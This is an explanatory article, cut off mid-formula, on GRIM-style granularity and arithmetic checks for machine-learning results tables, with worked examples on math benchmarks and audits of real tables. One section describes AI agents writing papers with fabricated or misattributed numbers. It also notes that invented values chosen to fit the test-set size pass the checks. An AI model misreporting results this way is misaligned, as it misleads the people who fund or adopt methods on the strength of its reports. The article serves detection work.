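# Arithmetic and granularity checks for machine-learning results tables

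## Why some reported numbers are impossible

Machine-learning papers usually report their results in a table of scores. Readers seldom have access to the experiment behind the table, but they can check whether the scores are arithmetically possible. An accuracy is the number of correct answers divided by the number of questions, so only certain values can occur, and a column of averages must match the columns it is computed from. A *consistency check* tests whether the reported numbers could all be true together, given the experiment as the paper describes it. The best-known checks come from psychology, where researchers developed them in the mid-2010s to screen published articles. Several of them also apply to machine learning.

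### A results table and its terms

The invented table below has the usual layout, with methods as rows and benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) as columns. Each cell gives the mean and standard deviation of accuracy, in percent, over three runs.

| Method | Benchmark A (200 questions) | Benchmark B (50 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 71.2 ± 1.3 | 62.7 ± 3.1 |
| New method | 76.0 ± 1.3 | 68.4 ± 2.0 |

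A benchmark's *test set* is the set of questions used to compute the score, and N usually denotes the number of questions. The *baseline* is the existing method that the new one has to beat. A *run* is one complete training or evaluation with its own random seed, the number that fixes the random choices. Results vary from seed to seed, so authors do several runs and report the mean with an error bar. Here the error bar is the *standard deviation*, which measures the spread of scores across runs. Other papers use the *standard error*, which is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs, and authors often don't say which one they report.

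Suppose the baseline correctly answered 140, 142 and 145 of the 200 questions on Benchmark A in three runs. Those scores are 70.0%, 71.0% and 72.5%, with a mean of 71.1666…, which rounds to 71.2. Someone who sees only 71.2 knows the true mean was between 71.15 and 71.25. The range of true values that round to a reported number is its *rounding interval*.

Many datasets have no fixed test set, so researchers often use *cross-validation*. They split the data into, say, five equal parts, called *folds*, train on four and test on the fifth, and repeat until each fold has been the test set once. The reported number is then often an average over the folds.

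Papers on yes-or-no tasks usually report more than accuracy. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) gives an example with 1,000 test cases, of which 100 are positive (patients with a disease, for instance). The classifier finds 80 of the positives and misses 20. It wrongly labels 90 of the negatives as positive and correctly labels the other 810 as negative. These four counts of true and false positives and negatives make up the *confusion matrix*, and all the common scores can be calculated from them. Accuracy is 890/1,000, or 0.890. Recall, the share of positives that the classifier found, is 80/100, or 0.800. Precision, the share of cases labelled positive that really were positive, is 80/170, or 0.471. Papers rarely print the four counts.

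### The GRIM test

In a study of ten people, 17% cannot have agreed with a statement, because one person is 10% and two are 20%. *The Prevalence of Errors in Machine Learning Experiments* (Shepperd, Guo and colleagues, 2019) uses this example to explain the GRIM test (granularity-related inconsistency of means), which Brown and Heathers devised for psychology in *The GRIM test* (2016). A score built from counts can take only certain values, and a *granularity check* such as GRIM tests whether the reported score is one of them. The mean of N whole numbers, for example, must be a multiple of 1/N, because their sum is a whole number.

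Brown and Heathers begin with a made-up study in which 28 people rate, from 1 to 7, how strongly they believe that pigs can fly. The reported mean is 5.19, which no set of whole-number ratings can produce. A total of 145 points divided by 28 rounds to 5.18, and the next possible total, 146, gives 5.21.

The same test can be written with the rounding interval. For a mean M printed to D decimal places, the total of the N answers must lie between (M − 0.5 × 10⁻ᴰ) × N and (M + 0.5 × 10⁻ᴰ) × N. If no whole number lies in that range, the mean is impossible. For the flying pigs, the range runs from 145.18 to 145.46.

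Accuracy is also a mean, with each correct answer counted as one and each wrong answer as zero, so the test applies to the table above. One cell, the new method's 68.4 on Benchmark B, fails. Three runs on the benchmark's 50 questions give 150 answers. The mean accuracy would be reported as 68.0 if 102 answers were correct and 68.7 if 103 were, so no whole number of correct answers gives 68.4.

The gaps between possible values shrink as N grows. With two decimal places, the test cannot detect errors once N reaches 100, because every two-decimal value is then possible. For a percentage with one decimal place, the limit is 1,000, because the percentage is equivalent to a fraction with three. In an example from Brown and Heathers, 29.1% of 847 people is impossible because 246 people would be 29.0% and 247 would be 29.2%. Below the limit, whether the test catches any single error depends on chance.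 With N = 75 and two decimals, a mistyped mean has a 75% chance of matching a possible value and going undetected, but the chance that six mistyped means all do so is only 17.8%.

The test also depends on facts about the experiment that a reader can get wrong. The commentary *Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* (2026) collects such mistakes. In one dispute, over experiments on whether men can smell sexual arousal, a critic judged several means impossible by assuming that each participant had contributed one whole-number rating. The experimenters replied that each participant's score was an average of two or three ratings, which makes the possible values two or three times as dense. Some of the means were therefore possible after all. A dropped zero can also change the result. With 16 participants, a mean of 3.4 passes if it was rounded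 to one decimal place but fails if it stands for 3.40.

Brown and Heathers tried the test on 260 recent articles from three leading psychology journals. They set aside 189, mostly because the samples were too large or the articles reported no suitable whole-number data. Of the remaining 71, 36 had at least one mean that did not fit the stated sample size, and 16 had several. This rate of about half applies to articles with small samples and is weak evidence about the rest of the literature. Even for those 71, it is probably an undercount, because the test misses many wrong means when N is close to the limit.

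*The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)* (Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues, 2015) introduced statcheck, a program that finds the significance tests in an article's text and uses the other numbers printed with each test to recompute its p-value (the probability of a result at least as extreme if there were no real effect). Of 258,105 p-values from eight journals, 9.7% did not match the recomputed value, and 49.6% of the articles that reported such tests had at least one mismatch.

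### The general form of a consistency check

GRIM checks means, and Anaya (2016) soon extended it to standard deviations in *The GRIMMER test*. These tests share one procedure, which Fazekas and Kovács (2023), in *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems*, reduce to the question "could the experiment have yielded the reported scores?" The tester lists every raw outcome the described experiment allows, computes the scores each would give, and looks for an outcome whose scores all match the reported ones at the reported precision. If there is none, the report is inconsistent.

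The earlier test set with 100 positive and 900 negative cases has 101 × 901 = 91,001 possible confusion matrices, because the number of true positives can be anything from 0 to 100, the number of true negatives can be anything from 0 to 900, and the other two counts follow by subtraction. If a paper reports an accuracy of 0.890, a recall of 0.800 and a precision of 0.500 on this test set, each score is possible alone. But a recall of 0.800 requires exactly 80 true positives, and an accuracy of 0.890 then requires 810 true negatives. That leaves 90 false positives and a precision of 80/170 = 0.471, so none of the 91,001 matrices gives all three reported scores.

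In GRIM, the outcomes to list are the possible totals. An *arithmetic check* recomputes a reported total, average, difference or percentage from other reported numbers. It has even fewer outcomes to consider, because those numbers can vary only within their rounding intervals. If the invented table had a column for the average of the two benchmarks, the new method's entry could be 72.2 but not 73.2.

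Any check of this kind needs the reported scores, the uncertainty that rounding adds, and a description of the experiment. Kovács and Fazekas name these three inputs in *mlscorecheck* (2023), which describes their software package of the same name. The rounding uncertainty is easy to get slightly wrong. A printed 0.945 normally stands for a value between 0.9445 and 0.9455, but if the authors may have cut off digits instead of rounding, the checker has to allow a margin twice as wide. Readers most often lack the description of the experiment. Baygin and colleagues therefore keep a separate verdict, "not assessable", for reports that give too little information for a check, which is common in audits of machine-learning papers.

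Fazekas and Kovács stress that a check like this is numerical, not statistical. It involves no significance level or accepted rate of false alarms, so when the list contains no match, the scores and the description certainly contradict each other. The check does not show which is wrong. In the example above, the precision may be a typing error, or all three scores may be correct for a test set with a different number of positives.

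### Impossible and implausible

A result is *impossible* if no outcome of the described experiment could produce it. It is *implausible* if some outcome could produce it but outside knowledge makes that outcome hard to believe.

Suppose twenty people answer a question on a scale from 1 to 7, and the reported mean is 4.00 with a standard deviation of 3.08. These numbers are possible, but only if ten people chose 1 and ten chose 7. That would be very odd for most questions, but arithmetic does not rule it out. *unsum*, a package for the statistics language R, finds such cases by brute force. It takes a mean, a standard deviation, a sample size and the two ends of the scale, and lists every sample that could have produced them. If the list is empty, the numbers are impossible. Otherwise, a person still has to judge whether any of the samples looks like real data. Jung, Hussey and Elson present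 *unsum* and several related tools in *An overview of tools for detecting irregularities in reported summary statistics*. They also mention that Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of health research, is about to require a set of forensic checks in all its reviews.

In machine learning, the outside knowledge is mostly about baselines and hardware. If several groups have measured a baseline at around 71% on Benchmark A and a new paper reports 58.0% for it, the number is possible (348 correct answers out of 600). But the gap is a reason to ask how the authors ran the baseline, particularly because a weak baseline makes the new method look better. Such a comparison is a *plausibility check*, and it usually gives only grounds for doubt. The exception is when the outside knowledge is a strict limit. A program cannot run faster than its chip physically allows, so a reported speed above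 that limit is false.

### Error and fraud

A failed check does not show what caused the failure. Nuijten and colleagues give the example of an author who types a test statistic as 1.203 instead of 12.03. Although the reported p-value is correct, statcheck flags the result as a gross inconsistency, meaning that the recomputed p-value changes whether the result counts as significant.

The best evidence on causes comes from Brown and Heathers, who requested the data behind the 21 more serious cases and received it for nine. All nine articles contained real reporting errors. In most of them, at least some of the flagged means were right but the stated sample size was wrong, typically because the text still counted participants who had dropped out of the analysis. In one article, a spreadsheet formula covered the wrong cells, so the calculation for one group included the other group's mean and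 standard deviation as if they were two more participants. One flagged measure was a false alarm because Brown and Heathers had mistaken a multi-item score for a single question.

So innocent explanations are common, but it is hard to say how common from nine volunteers, because authors with something to hide had good reason not to answer. Brown and Heathers expected never to see the data for eight of the 21 articles, and they did not rule out manipulation in some cases. Heathers's later book on these methods also emphasizes that an inconsistency is not automatic proof of misconduct, as Motulsky notes in *Book Review*.

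Combining several checks can narrow down the cause of an impossible number. If a paper reports an impossible mean of 5.63 for 44 people, but the significance test printed next to it is correct for a mean of 5.36, somebody almost certainly swapped two digits. It is more worrying when the test statistic exactly matches the one recomputed from the printed means, even though one of those means is impossible. Real test statistics come from unrounded data, so recomputing them from rounded means usually gives a slightly different answer. Brown and Heathers therefore take an exact match in this case as a strong sign that somebody produced the statistic with a calculator and not from data.

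### Papers written by AI systems

AI agents can now run experiments and write complete papers about them. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) describe in *Beyond fabrication* how a human analyst can answer questions about a report, while an agent's report often goes to people who never see the code, logs or intermediate files. These readers may still use the reported numbers to decide whether to fund a project or adopt a method. Consistency checks suit them because the checks need only the table and a description of the experiment.

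How much the checks can find depends on how a number went wrong. A *fabricated* number, one that no experiment produced, isn't tied to a count of correct answers, so on a small test set it will often be impossible. In a single run on 50 questions, accuracy moves in steps of 2 percentage points, so an accuracy picked at random with one decimal place has about a 1 in 20 chance of being possible. On a test set of 1,000 questions, every accuracy with one decimal place is possible, so the check can't detect a fabricated one. An agent or person who knows the number of test questions can also choose a value that fits.

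A *misattributed* number is a real experimental result that the paper reports for the wrong experiment, metric or run. Alfaqeeh and colleagues point out that the older checks test only whether reported numbers are consistent with one another, and a misattributed number can be. If an agent copies an accuracy from the wrong run on the same test set, that accuracy is still a whole number of correct answers divided by the size of the test set, so it always passes a granularity check.

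## Mathematics benchmarks: which accuracies are possible

Researchers usually test language models' mathematical ability on a few public benchmarks, which differ greatly in size. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students, has 15 questions and two versions a year, so a benchmark made from one year's AIME has 30 questions. AMC'23, from the 2023 American Mathematics Competitions, has 40. *SWI* (2025), a paper on language-model reasoning, lists both sizes and also describes MATH-500, a sample of 500 questions from the test set of a larger benchmark called MATH. GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, has 1,319 test questions, and *VERS* (2026) includes an experiment on all of them. By contrast, the granularity check is almost useless on CIFAR-10, an image-classification benchmark with 10,000 test images.

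### The check on one accuracy

An accuracy *a* reported on *N* questions passes the GRIM test only if *k*/*N* rounds to *a* for some whole number *k* of correct answers.

One pass over the 30 AIME questions cannot give an accuracy of 71.5%. A score that rounds to 71.5% must lie between 71.45% and 71.55%, which would require between 21.435 and 21.465 correct answers, and there is no whole number in that range. The nearest possible scores are 70.0%, for 21 correct answers, and 73.3%, for 22.

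For a single pass reported to one decimal place, AIME scores end in .0, .3 or .7, and AMC'23 scores are multiples of 2.5. MATH-500 scores are multiples of 0.2, so their last digit is always even.

The same 71.5% is possible if the model answered each AIME question 64 times. That makes 1,920 answers, and getting 1,373 of them right gives 71.5%. So N in the formula has to be the number of scored answers, which can be much larger than the number of questions.

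### How many wrong numbers the check can catch

A percentage printed to *d* decimal places can take about 10^(d+2) values, which is 1,000 for one decimal and 10,000 for two. If the number of questions, N, is below 10^(d+2), neighbouring accuracies are more than one unit of the last digit apart, so no two print as the same number. About N of the printable values are then possible, a share of about N/10^(d+2). Once N reaches 10^(d+2), neighbouring accuracies are at most one unit apart and every printable value is possible, which gives the limit of 1,000 for percentages with one decimal.

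*GRIM*, part of the documentation for scrutiny, an R package for checks of this kind, gives the equivalent probability that a random value fails as max(0, (10^D − N × L)/10^D). D is the number of decimals when the score is written as a proportion, which is two more than for a percentage. L was originally the number of questionnaire items averaged for each participant, and on a benchmark it is the number of answers sampled for each question.

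| Benchmark | Scored answers | Step (points) | Possible values, one decimal | Possible values, two decimals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME, one pass | 30 | 3.33 | 3% | 0.3% |
| AMC'23, one pass | 40 | 2.5 | 4% | 0.4% |
| AIME, 10 answers per question | 300 | 0.33 | 30% | 3% |
| MATH-500, one pass | 500 | 0.2 | 50% | 5% |
| GSM8K, one pass | 1,319 | 0.076 | all | 13% |
| AIME, 64 answers per question | 1,920 | 0.052 | all | 19% |
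| MATH-500, 16 answers per question | 8,000 | 0.0125 | all | 80% |
| CIFAR-10, one pass | 10,000 | 0.01 | all | all |

The second decimal place has little statistical meaning on a benchmark of 30 questions, but it makes the check ten times as selective.

These percentages apply to a number with random digits, but real mistakes aren't random. If an author gets only the last digit of an AIME score wrong, the result is always impossible, because the next possible score is more than three points away. But 73.3 mistyped as 63.3 passes, because ten points equal exactly three questions. On MATH-500, the check always catches a last digit that is off by one but never catches one that is off by two.

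Checking several scores is much more informative than checking one. If a share *p* of the printable values is possible, then *m* invented scores all pass with probability p^m. One invented MATH-500 score with one decimal passes half the time, but five all pass only about 3% of the time. For GSM8K with two decimals, two invented scores both pass less than 2% of the time. Where *p* is 1, as on CIFAR-10, checking more scores doesn't help.

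The multiplication assumes that whoever invented the scores chose each one independently and without regard to the possible values. This assumption can easily be false. Invented MATH-500 scores of 72.0, 74.0 and 77.0 all pass, because every whole percentage is possible on 500 questions. Adding invented gains of 1.4 and 3.0 points to a real baseline of 71.2 also produces scores that pass, because the baseline and both gains are multiples of 0.2. Rows copied from earlier papers shouldn't count towards *m*.

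### Several answers per question

The most common innocent reason a score fails the check is that it is an average over repeated answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes the usual procedure. The model answers each question several times with some randomness, and the score, called pass@1, is the share of all answers that are correct. DeepSeek used 64 answers per question for AIME and 16 for MATH-500. Its model scored 79.8% on AIME and 97.3% on MATH-500. Neither score is possible with one answer per question, because 24 correct answers on AIME would give 80.0% and the last digit of a MATH-500 score would always be even. Both are possible with repeated answers, but so is every other score with one decimal, so the check can no longer detect errors.

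In a majority vote, the evaluator scores only the most common of the model's 64 answers to each question, so the number of scored answers is 30 again. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) quotes both kinds of AIME score for R1-Zero, a sister model. The ordinary score, 71.0%, is impossible for 30 answers, and the majority-vote score, 86.7%, is 26 out of 30.

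Readers sometimes mistake an averaged score for an impossible one. In *AIME2024 has 30 Tests*, a post on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, fblgit (2025) objected to an AIME score of 80.96% for a Perplexity model. The poster took DeepSeek's 79.8% to mean 24 correct answers and argued that the next possible score was 83.3%. Somebody replied that the decimals probably came from averaging several runs. Averaging can produce scores between those two, but not every number of runs can produce 80.96%. With 64 answers per question, the nearest possible scores are 80.94% and 80.99%, and the smallest number of complete runs that gives 80.96% is 38. Perplexity may have used an unusual number of runs, or some answers may be missing from the average.

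Scores on small benchmarks need to be averaged over several runs because single runs are noisy. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues recommend at least ten runs in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) for benchmarks like AIME, where one question moves the score by 3.3 points. The models they surveyed had AIME scores based on anything from 1 to 64 answers per question, so a checker has to look up the number for each model.

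The paper's own results are a good test of the check, because the paper states the number of runs and the models' outputs are public. Ten runs of 30 questions make 300 answers, so every AIME score in the main table should end in .0, .3 or .7. Of the 68 AIME scores, 61 do. Only about 20 would if the final digits were random, so the table clearly comes from something very close to the experiment described. The other seven scores could not have come from ten runs of 30 questions.

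The most obvious explanation is that some runs are missing. One of the seven scores, 24.4%, is 66 correct answers out of 270, which would be nine runs. Six of the seven scores fit some number of runs below ten, but this is weak evidence, because a checker who chooses the number of runs after seeing the score can fit about two thirds of the one-decimal values that fail for ten runs. The evidence is slightly stronger for one model, OpenThinker. Its score on the 2024 AIME, 30.5%, fits seven runs and no other number up to ten. Its AMC'23 score, 71.4%, is the only one in the table that fails for ten runs, and it also fits seven (200 out of 280).

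A public leaderboard, Vals AI's *AIME* (2026), shows a similar pattern. The evaluation company ran each model eight times on the 60 questions from 2024 and 2025, for a total of 480 answers per model. It prints scores to two decimals, so fewer than 5% of printable values are possible. Of the 96 scores, 83 are possible and 13 are not. One of the 13, 90.56%, would fit three runs instead of eight (163 out of 180). Another, 96.68%, is 0.01 percentage points away from a possible score. Vals AI gives no reason for the mismatches. If it had made up its scores, only about five of the 96 would have been possible, so incomplete runs or small processing errors are much likelier explanations than invention.

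### Questions that drop out

The number of questions can also be smaller than the benchmark's official size. Khan (2025), in *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore*, compared three ways of prompting a model on GSM8K. The script that reads the reference answers failed on two of the 1,319 questions, so Khan left them out. With each of two prompts, the model answered 1,238 of the remaining 1,317 questions correctly, which is 94.00%. This score is impossible on 1,319 questions, because 1,239 correct answers are 93.93% and 1,240 are 94.01%. A reader who used the official size would therefore have flagged a correct result. The third prompt's 96.36% is possible with either number of questions. Khan states the exclusion and prints the counts, so readers can check the scores, but many papers do neither.

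Other changes to GSM8K are larger. *KisMATH* (2025) drew 1,000 of its test questions at random, removed nine as ambiguous and parsed 983 of the rest. *VERS* runs its main test on the 997 questions left over from earlier experiments, and also tests on all 1,319. *SWI* uses GSM8K-Platinum, a cleaned-up edition whose makers corrected wrong reference answers and deleted badly written questions. Only the deletions change which scores are possible, because they reduce the number of questions.

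The name MATH can refer to test sets of different sizes. The full test set has 5,000 questions, MATH-500 has 500, and Epoch AI's *MATH Level 5* uses the 1,324 hardest. A score of 71.54% is impossible on MATH-500 but equals exactly 3,577 correct answers on the full test set. Researchers also use much smaller samples to save money. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) tests models on the full GSM8K test set and on 100 of its questions, among other sets.

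Even the official size of a test set is not always easy to find. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), which introduced GSM8K, gives it as "1K test problems", which is too vague for the check. *Latent Thinking Optimization* (2025) gives 1,318, one fewer than the usual 1,319. An error of one question can cause a false alarm. A model that gets 900 of 1,319 questions right scores 68.23%, and no number of correct answers out of 1,318 gives that score.

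For these reasons, *Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* recommends wording every failure as a conditional. The first example above would become "71.5% is impossible if the model answered each of the 30 questions once". The authors can also see from the condition what information would explain the failure.

### Partial credit and rounding

If graders can give half a point, a test of 30 questions has 60 steps instead of 30, and 71.7% becomes possible (21.5 points). Brown and Heathers handle the equivalent problem in questionnaires by multiplying the number of participants by the number of items averaged. The same correction works here if every question has the same set of possible marks. AIME doesn't need it because each answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, marked right or wrong.

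Some authors cut off digits instead of rounding. Hochlehnert and colleagues seem to have done so in a small side experiment that compared two evaluation programs on AIME over three runs. The four scores are 26.6, 26.6, 22.2 and 17.7. Three runs make 90 answers, of which 24 correct would be 26.67%, which rounds to 26.7, and 16 correct would be 17.78%, which rounds to 17.8. Three of the four scores are therefore impossible under normal rounding, but all four are possible if the digits after the first decimal place were cut off.

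If the checker knows that a paper cuts off digits instead of rounding, the check loses no power, because the interval shifts but keeps its width. Usually the checker doesn't know and has to double the margin, as *Preliminaries* in the mlscorecheck documentation suggests. This also doubles the share of values that count as possible. On AIME the share rises from 3% to 6%, which hardly matters, but on MATH-500 with one decimal it rises from 50% to 100%.

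Rounding exact halves causes a subtler problem. Ten runs of AMC'23 make 400 answers, so scores move in steps of 0.25 points and many end in exactly .25 or .75. The convention taught in schools rounds 73.25 up to 73.3, but much scientific software rounds halves to the nearest even digit, which gives 73.2. Hochlehnert and colleagues' table has ten AMC'23 scores that end in .2 and none that end in .3, so their software evidently used the even-digit rule. A checker using the school convention would have declared all ten impossible. Brown and Heathers avoided this error by accepting exact halves rounded either way, and scrutiny does the same by default.

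### Scores that are not simple fractions

Many machine-learning scores don't come from dividing one count by another. BLEU, a score for machine translation, measures how much the output's words and phrases overlap with those of a reference translation, and it penalizes short output. It uses counts, but they can combine in so many ways that almost any printed value can occur. Perplexity, which measures how well a language model predicts a text, depends on probabilities and can take any value from 1 upwards.

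For the area under the curve (AUC), a common score for classifiers, the granularity check is useful only when the test set is very small. The AUC is the share of positive–negative pairs in which the classifier ranks the positive case higher, with ties counting as half, so it can take only certain values. With 5 positive and 8 negative cases there are 40 pairs, and without ties the AUC must be a multiple of 0.025. But 100 positive and 900 negative cases make 90,000 pairs, and even without ties the AUC would have to be reported to five decimals before any value could be ruled out.

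Such scores can still be checked against their limits and against one another. A perplexity below 1 or an AUC above 1 is impossible. Perplexity is also the exponential of the average loss per token (a word or piece of a word), if the loss is in natural logarithms. If a paper reports a loss of 2.00, its perplexity on the same text must be between 7.35 and 7.43. mlscorecheck applies such checks to regression, where models predict continuous quantities. For example, the mean absolute error cannot exceed the root mean squared error on the same data. On yes-or-no tasks, relations between scores can make results on large test sets checkable again, because accuracy, precision and recall all come from the same confusion matrix.

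## Repeated runs: which averages and error bars are possible

An accuracy averaged over several runs usually comes with an error bar, and on a small benchmark both can take only certain values. Suppose a paper reports 41.1 ± 0.3 over three runs on the 30 questions of one year's AIME. Three runs produce 90 answers, so the mean moves in steps of 1/90, or 1.11 points. A mean of 41.1% is possible because it is 37 correct answers out of 90, but an error bar of 0.3 is impossible. Since 37 isn't divisible by 3, the runs can't all have the same score, and a difference of even one question between runs makes the error bar at least 0.9.

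### The possible values for three runs

Suppose the lowest of the three runs has *c* correct answers and the other two have *c* + *a* and *c* + *b*. The squared distances from the mean add up to 2(a² − ab + b²)/3. The usual standard deviation divides this sum by the number of runs minus one, which is 2, and takes the square root. Multiplying by 100/N converts the result from questions to percentage points:

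SD = √((a² − ab + b²)/3) × 100/N

If two runs tie and the third gets one more question right, then a = 0 and b = 1, and on 30 questions the standard deviation is 1.92 points, the smallest possible value above zero.

Authors don't all use this formula. Most statistical software divides by n − 1, where n is the number of runs, but scrutiny's *GRIMMER basics* names NumPy as the main exception. NumPy is the standard numerical library for Python, the language of most machine-learning code, and its standard-deviation function divides by n by default. Authors may also print the standard error, which for three runs is the standard deviation divided by √3. "±" can therefore mean four things, and the table gives the smallest values for each on 30 questions.

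| Extra correct answers in the three runs | SD, dividing by n − 1 | SD, dividing by n | Standard error, n − 1 | Standard error, n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 1.92 | 1.57 | 1.11 | 0.91 |
| 0, 1, 2 | 3.33 | 2.72 | 1.92 | 1.57 |
| 0, 0, 2 | 3.85 | 3.14 | 2.22 | 1.81 |
| 0, 1, 3 | 5.09 | 4.16 | 2.94 | 2.40 |
| 0, 0, 3 | 5.77 | 4.71 | 3.33 | 2.72 |

An error bar of 0.3 is impossible in every column. It can't be the half-width of a 95% confidence interval either, because that is at least about twice the standard error.

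The conclusion still depends on how the authors ran the experiment. If each "run" averaged 16 answers per question, N is 480 and ± 0.3 is possible. A single unscored answer can also produce ± 0.3. Suppose two runs got 25 of 30 right and the third got 24 of 29 because the program failed to score one answer. The result is 83.1 ± 0.3, and neither number is possible for three complete runs.

The check is much weaker when we don't know which formula the authors used. Of the 50 one-decimal values from 0.0 to 4.9, only four are possible if "±" means the usual standard deviation, but 20 are possible if it could have any of the four meanings.

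A check can raise a false alarm when a paper doesn't say whether its error bars are standard deviations or standard errors. On a 30-question test, runs with 13, 13 and 15 correct answers have a mean of 45.6% and a standard error of 2.2 points. A reader who takes the 2.2 for a standard deviation will wrongly conclude that the paper contains an arithmetic mistake, because no three runs with that mean have a standard deviation of 2.2. Dividing by n instead of n − 1 doesn't help, since the nearest values are then 1.6 and 3.1.

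### When the number of runs is wrong

With n runs on N questions, the smallest non-zero error bar occurs when all the runs tie except one, which differs by a single question. The standard deviation is then 100/(N√n) points and the standard error is 100/(Nn). On AIME, a standard deviation that rounds to 0.3 therefore requires at least 91 runs. A standard error that rounds to 0.3 requires at least ten, or nine if the software divides by n instead of n − 1. If a paper claims three runs and prints ± 0.3, the authors may have made ten or more runs and printed the standard error.

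The check can also expose a missing run. Suppose the authors planned three runs on a 30-question test, but one crashed and the other two got 13 and 14 questions right. They report 45.0 ± 2.4 "over three runs". Three runs cannot average 45.0%, because 40 correct answers out of 90 are 44.4% and 41 are 45.6%.

But if the two surviving runs got 12 and 14 right, the reported result is 43.3 ± 4.7 when the software divides by n − 1. Three runs with 12, 12 and 15 correct answers give the same numbers when it divides by n. The same coincidence occurs whenever two runs differ by an even number of questions. In these cases, the checker needs to know which formula the software used before drawing any conclusion.

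The check soon stops working on larger benchmarks. With three runs on MATH-500, every standard deviation reported to one decimal place is possible. At two decimal places, only 27 of the 100 values below 1.00 are possible, so the check can still catch a mistake. No check of this kind can show that the runs took place, because anyone can invent three whole numbers and calculate their mean and standard deviation correctly.

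### GRIMMER: testing the mean and the error bar together

A mean and a standard deviation can each be possible while the pair is not. Take 40.0 ± 1.9 over three AIME runs, with 1.9 as the usual standard deviation. A mean of 40.0% is 36 correct answers in total. A standard deviation of 1.9 requires two tied runs and a third that differs by one, and such runs always add up to one more or one less than a multiple of three. They can't add up to 36. (As a standard error, 1.9 would fit runs of 11, 12 and 13.)

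GRIMMER is the general form of this test. Anaya found it by listing every possible variance (the square of the standard deviation) for samples of whole numbers and noticing that the digits after the decimal point repeat. For five values, dividing by n, a variance between 0 and 1 can only be 0, 0.16, 0.24, 0.4, 0.56, 0.64, 0.8 or 0.96. The same endings recur whenever the whole part is even, and odd whole parts have their own set. Each ending is also possible only with certain means. For example, a variance of 0.16 requires a mean ending in .2 or .8. Anaya's program therefore checked that the mean passed GRIM, that the variance was on the list for that sample size, and that the mean and variance could occur together.

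He recorded the lists for samples of up to 99 values but found no simple repeating pattern for samples of two, three or four. Psychologists rarely have samples that small, but in machine learning, where each run counts as one value, samples of three are very common.

Later software replaced the lists with algebra. The version in scrutiny, called Analytic-GRIMMER, works out what the squares of the individual values must add up to:

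sum of squares = (n − 1) × SD² + (sum)²/n

If the values are whole numbers, the sum of their squares must also be a whole number. That sum and the sum of the values must be both odd or both even, because the same is true of any whole number and its square.

In their main table, Hochlehnert and colleagues report 3.3 ± 3.3 for a base model, Qwen2.5 7B, over ten AIME runs of 30 questions each. The mean corresponds to ten correct answers in 300. The standard deviation rounds to 3.3 points, so it lies between 3.25 and 3.35 points, or between 0.975 and 1.005 questions. If the software divided by n − 1, the squares of the ten correct-answer counts must add up to between 18.56 and 19.09, and the only whole number in that range is 19. But when whole numbers have an even sum, their squares do too, and these counts add up to ten. No ten runs can therefore give the reported result if the software divided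 by n − 1.

According to the changelog of the scrutiny package (2025), a repair in September 2024 changed some GRIMMER results, mainly for questionnaires with several items. In December 2025 the package began to print a warning every time GRIMMER ran, because its developer had learned of a bug that could make the odd-or-even test reject consistent numbers. The developer promised a fix in the next version. A GRIMMER failure from a 2025 version is worth recalculating by hand, which takes a few lines.

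The scrutiny package now also tests whether whole numbers can reach the required sum of squares, with a special rule for fewer than five values. This change matters more for machine learning than the previous one because it makes the test stricter for very small samples. For example, 43.3 ± 4.7 over three runs passes the odd-or-even test because the sum, 39, and the sum of squares, 511, are both odd, but no three whole numbers have that sum and sum of squares. For three runs, listing the combinations as in the table above gives the same answer and needs no software.

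According to Anaya, GRIMMER works best with few values, many decimals and a small standard deviation. The same applies to benchmark scores, except that the checker should count the decimals after converting points to questions. A tenth of a point is 0.03 questions on AIME but half a question on MATH-500, which is far too coarse for a test over three runs.

### A trial on a real table

Hochlehnert and colleagues print a standard deviation beside every score, so their table allows a larger test. Of the 61 AIME means that fit ten runs, three are 0.0 ± 0.0, which leaves 58 pairs of mean and standard deviation to check. If the software divided by n − 1, 52 of the 58 pairs are possible, compared with about 19 if the digits were random. If it divided by n, only 20 are possible, which is roughly what chance would give. The table doesn't give the formula, but it was clearly the one with n − 1.

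Some single cells show this too. A small model scored 0.3 ± 1.1, so one of its ten runs got one question right and the other nine got none. Dividing by n − 1 gives 1.05, which rounds to 1.1, while dividing by n gives exactly 1.0.

Seven of the AIME means could not be averages of ten runs. Six of them fit some smaller number of runs, and in five of those six, the standard deviation fits the same number. The results 24.4 ± 3.3, 28.9 ± 6.0 and 7.8 ± 3.3 all fit nine runs, 8.8 ± 2.5 fits eight, and OpenThinker's 30.5 ± 6.2 fits seven. By chance, about two of the six standard deviations would have fit.

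Two more results have a mean that is possible for ten runs but a standard deviation that is not, and both fit nine runs. One is the 3.3 ± 3.3 above. The other is 30.7 ± 3.2 for a model called LIMR. The same model's score on the 2025 exam is the 7.8 ± 3.3 that also fits nine runs. Missing runs now seem to explain at least some of the table's impossible values.

Missing runs don't explain every discrepancy. Six AIME results don't fit any number of runs up to ten, and four of them belong to two models, Eurus2 and the smaller Oat-Zero. OpenThinker's AMC'23 mean fits seven runs, but its error bar of 3.9 doesn't. The outputs are public, so somebody could settle the matter by counting them. None of this affects the paper's argument, since one missing run in ten seldom moves an average by more than a point.

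Runs and answers can disappear without the authors noticing. *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) examined 50 popular code repositories for training and evaluating AI agents. None of them reported how many attempts had failed, crashed or been skipped next to the score. In 31 of the cases graded, the code dropped failures without any visible count. An attempt here is one try at one task, so dropping one changes the number of questions in a run, as in the 83.1 ± 0.3 example, and different runs can lose different numbers of questions.

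### Error bars that are too large

Error bars also have an upper limit. If every score lies between 0 and 1 and the mean of n runs is m, the standard deviation can't exceed

√(n/(n − 1) × m(1 − m))

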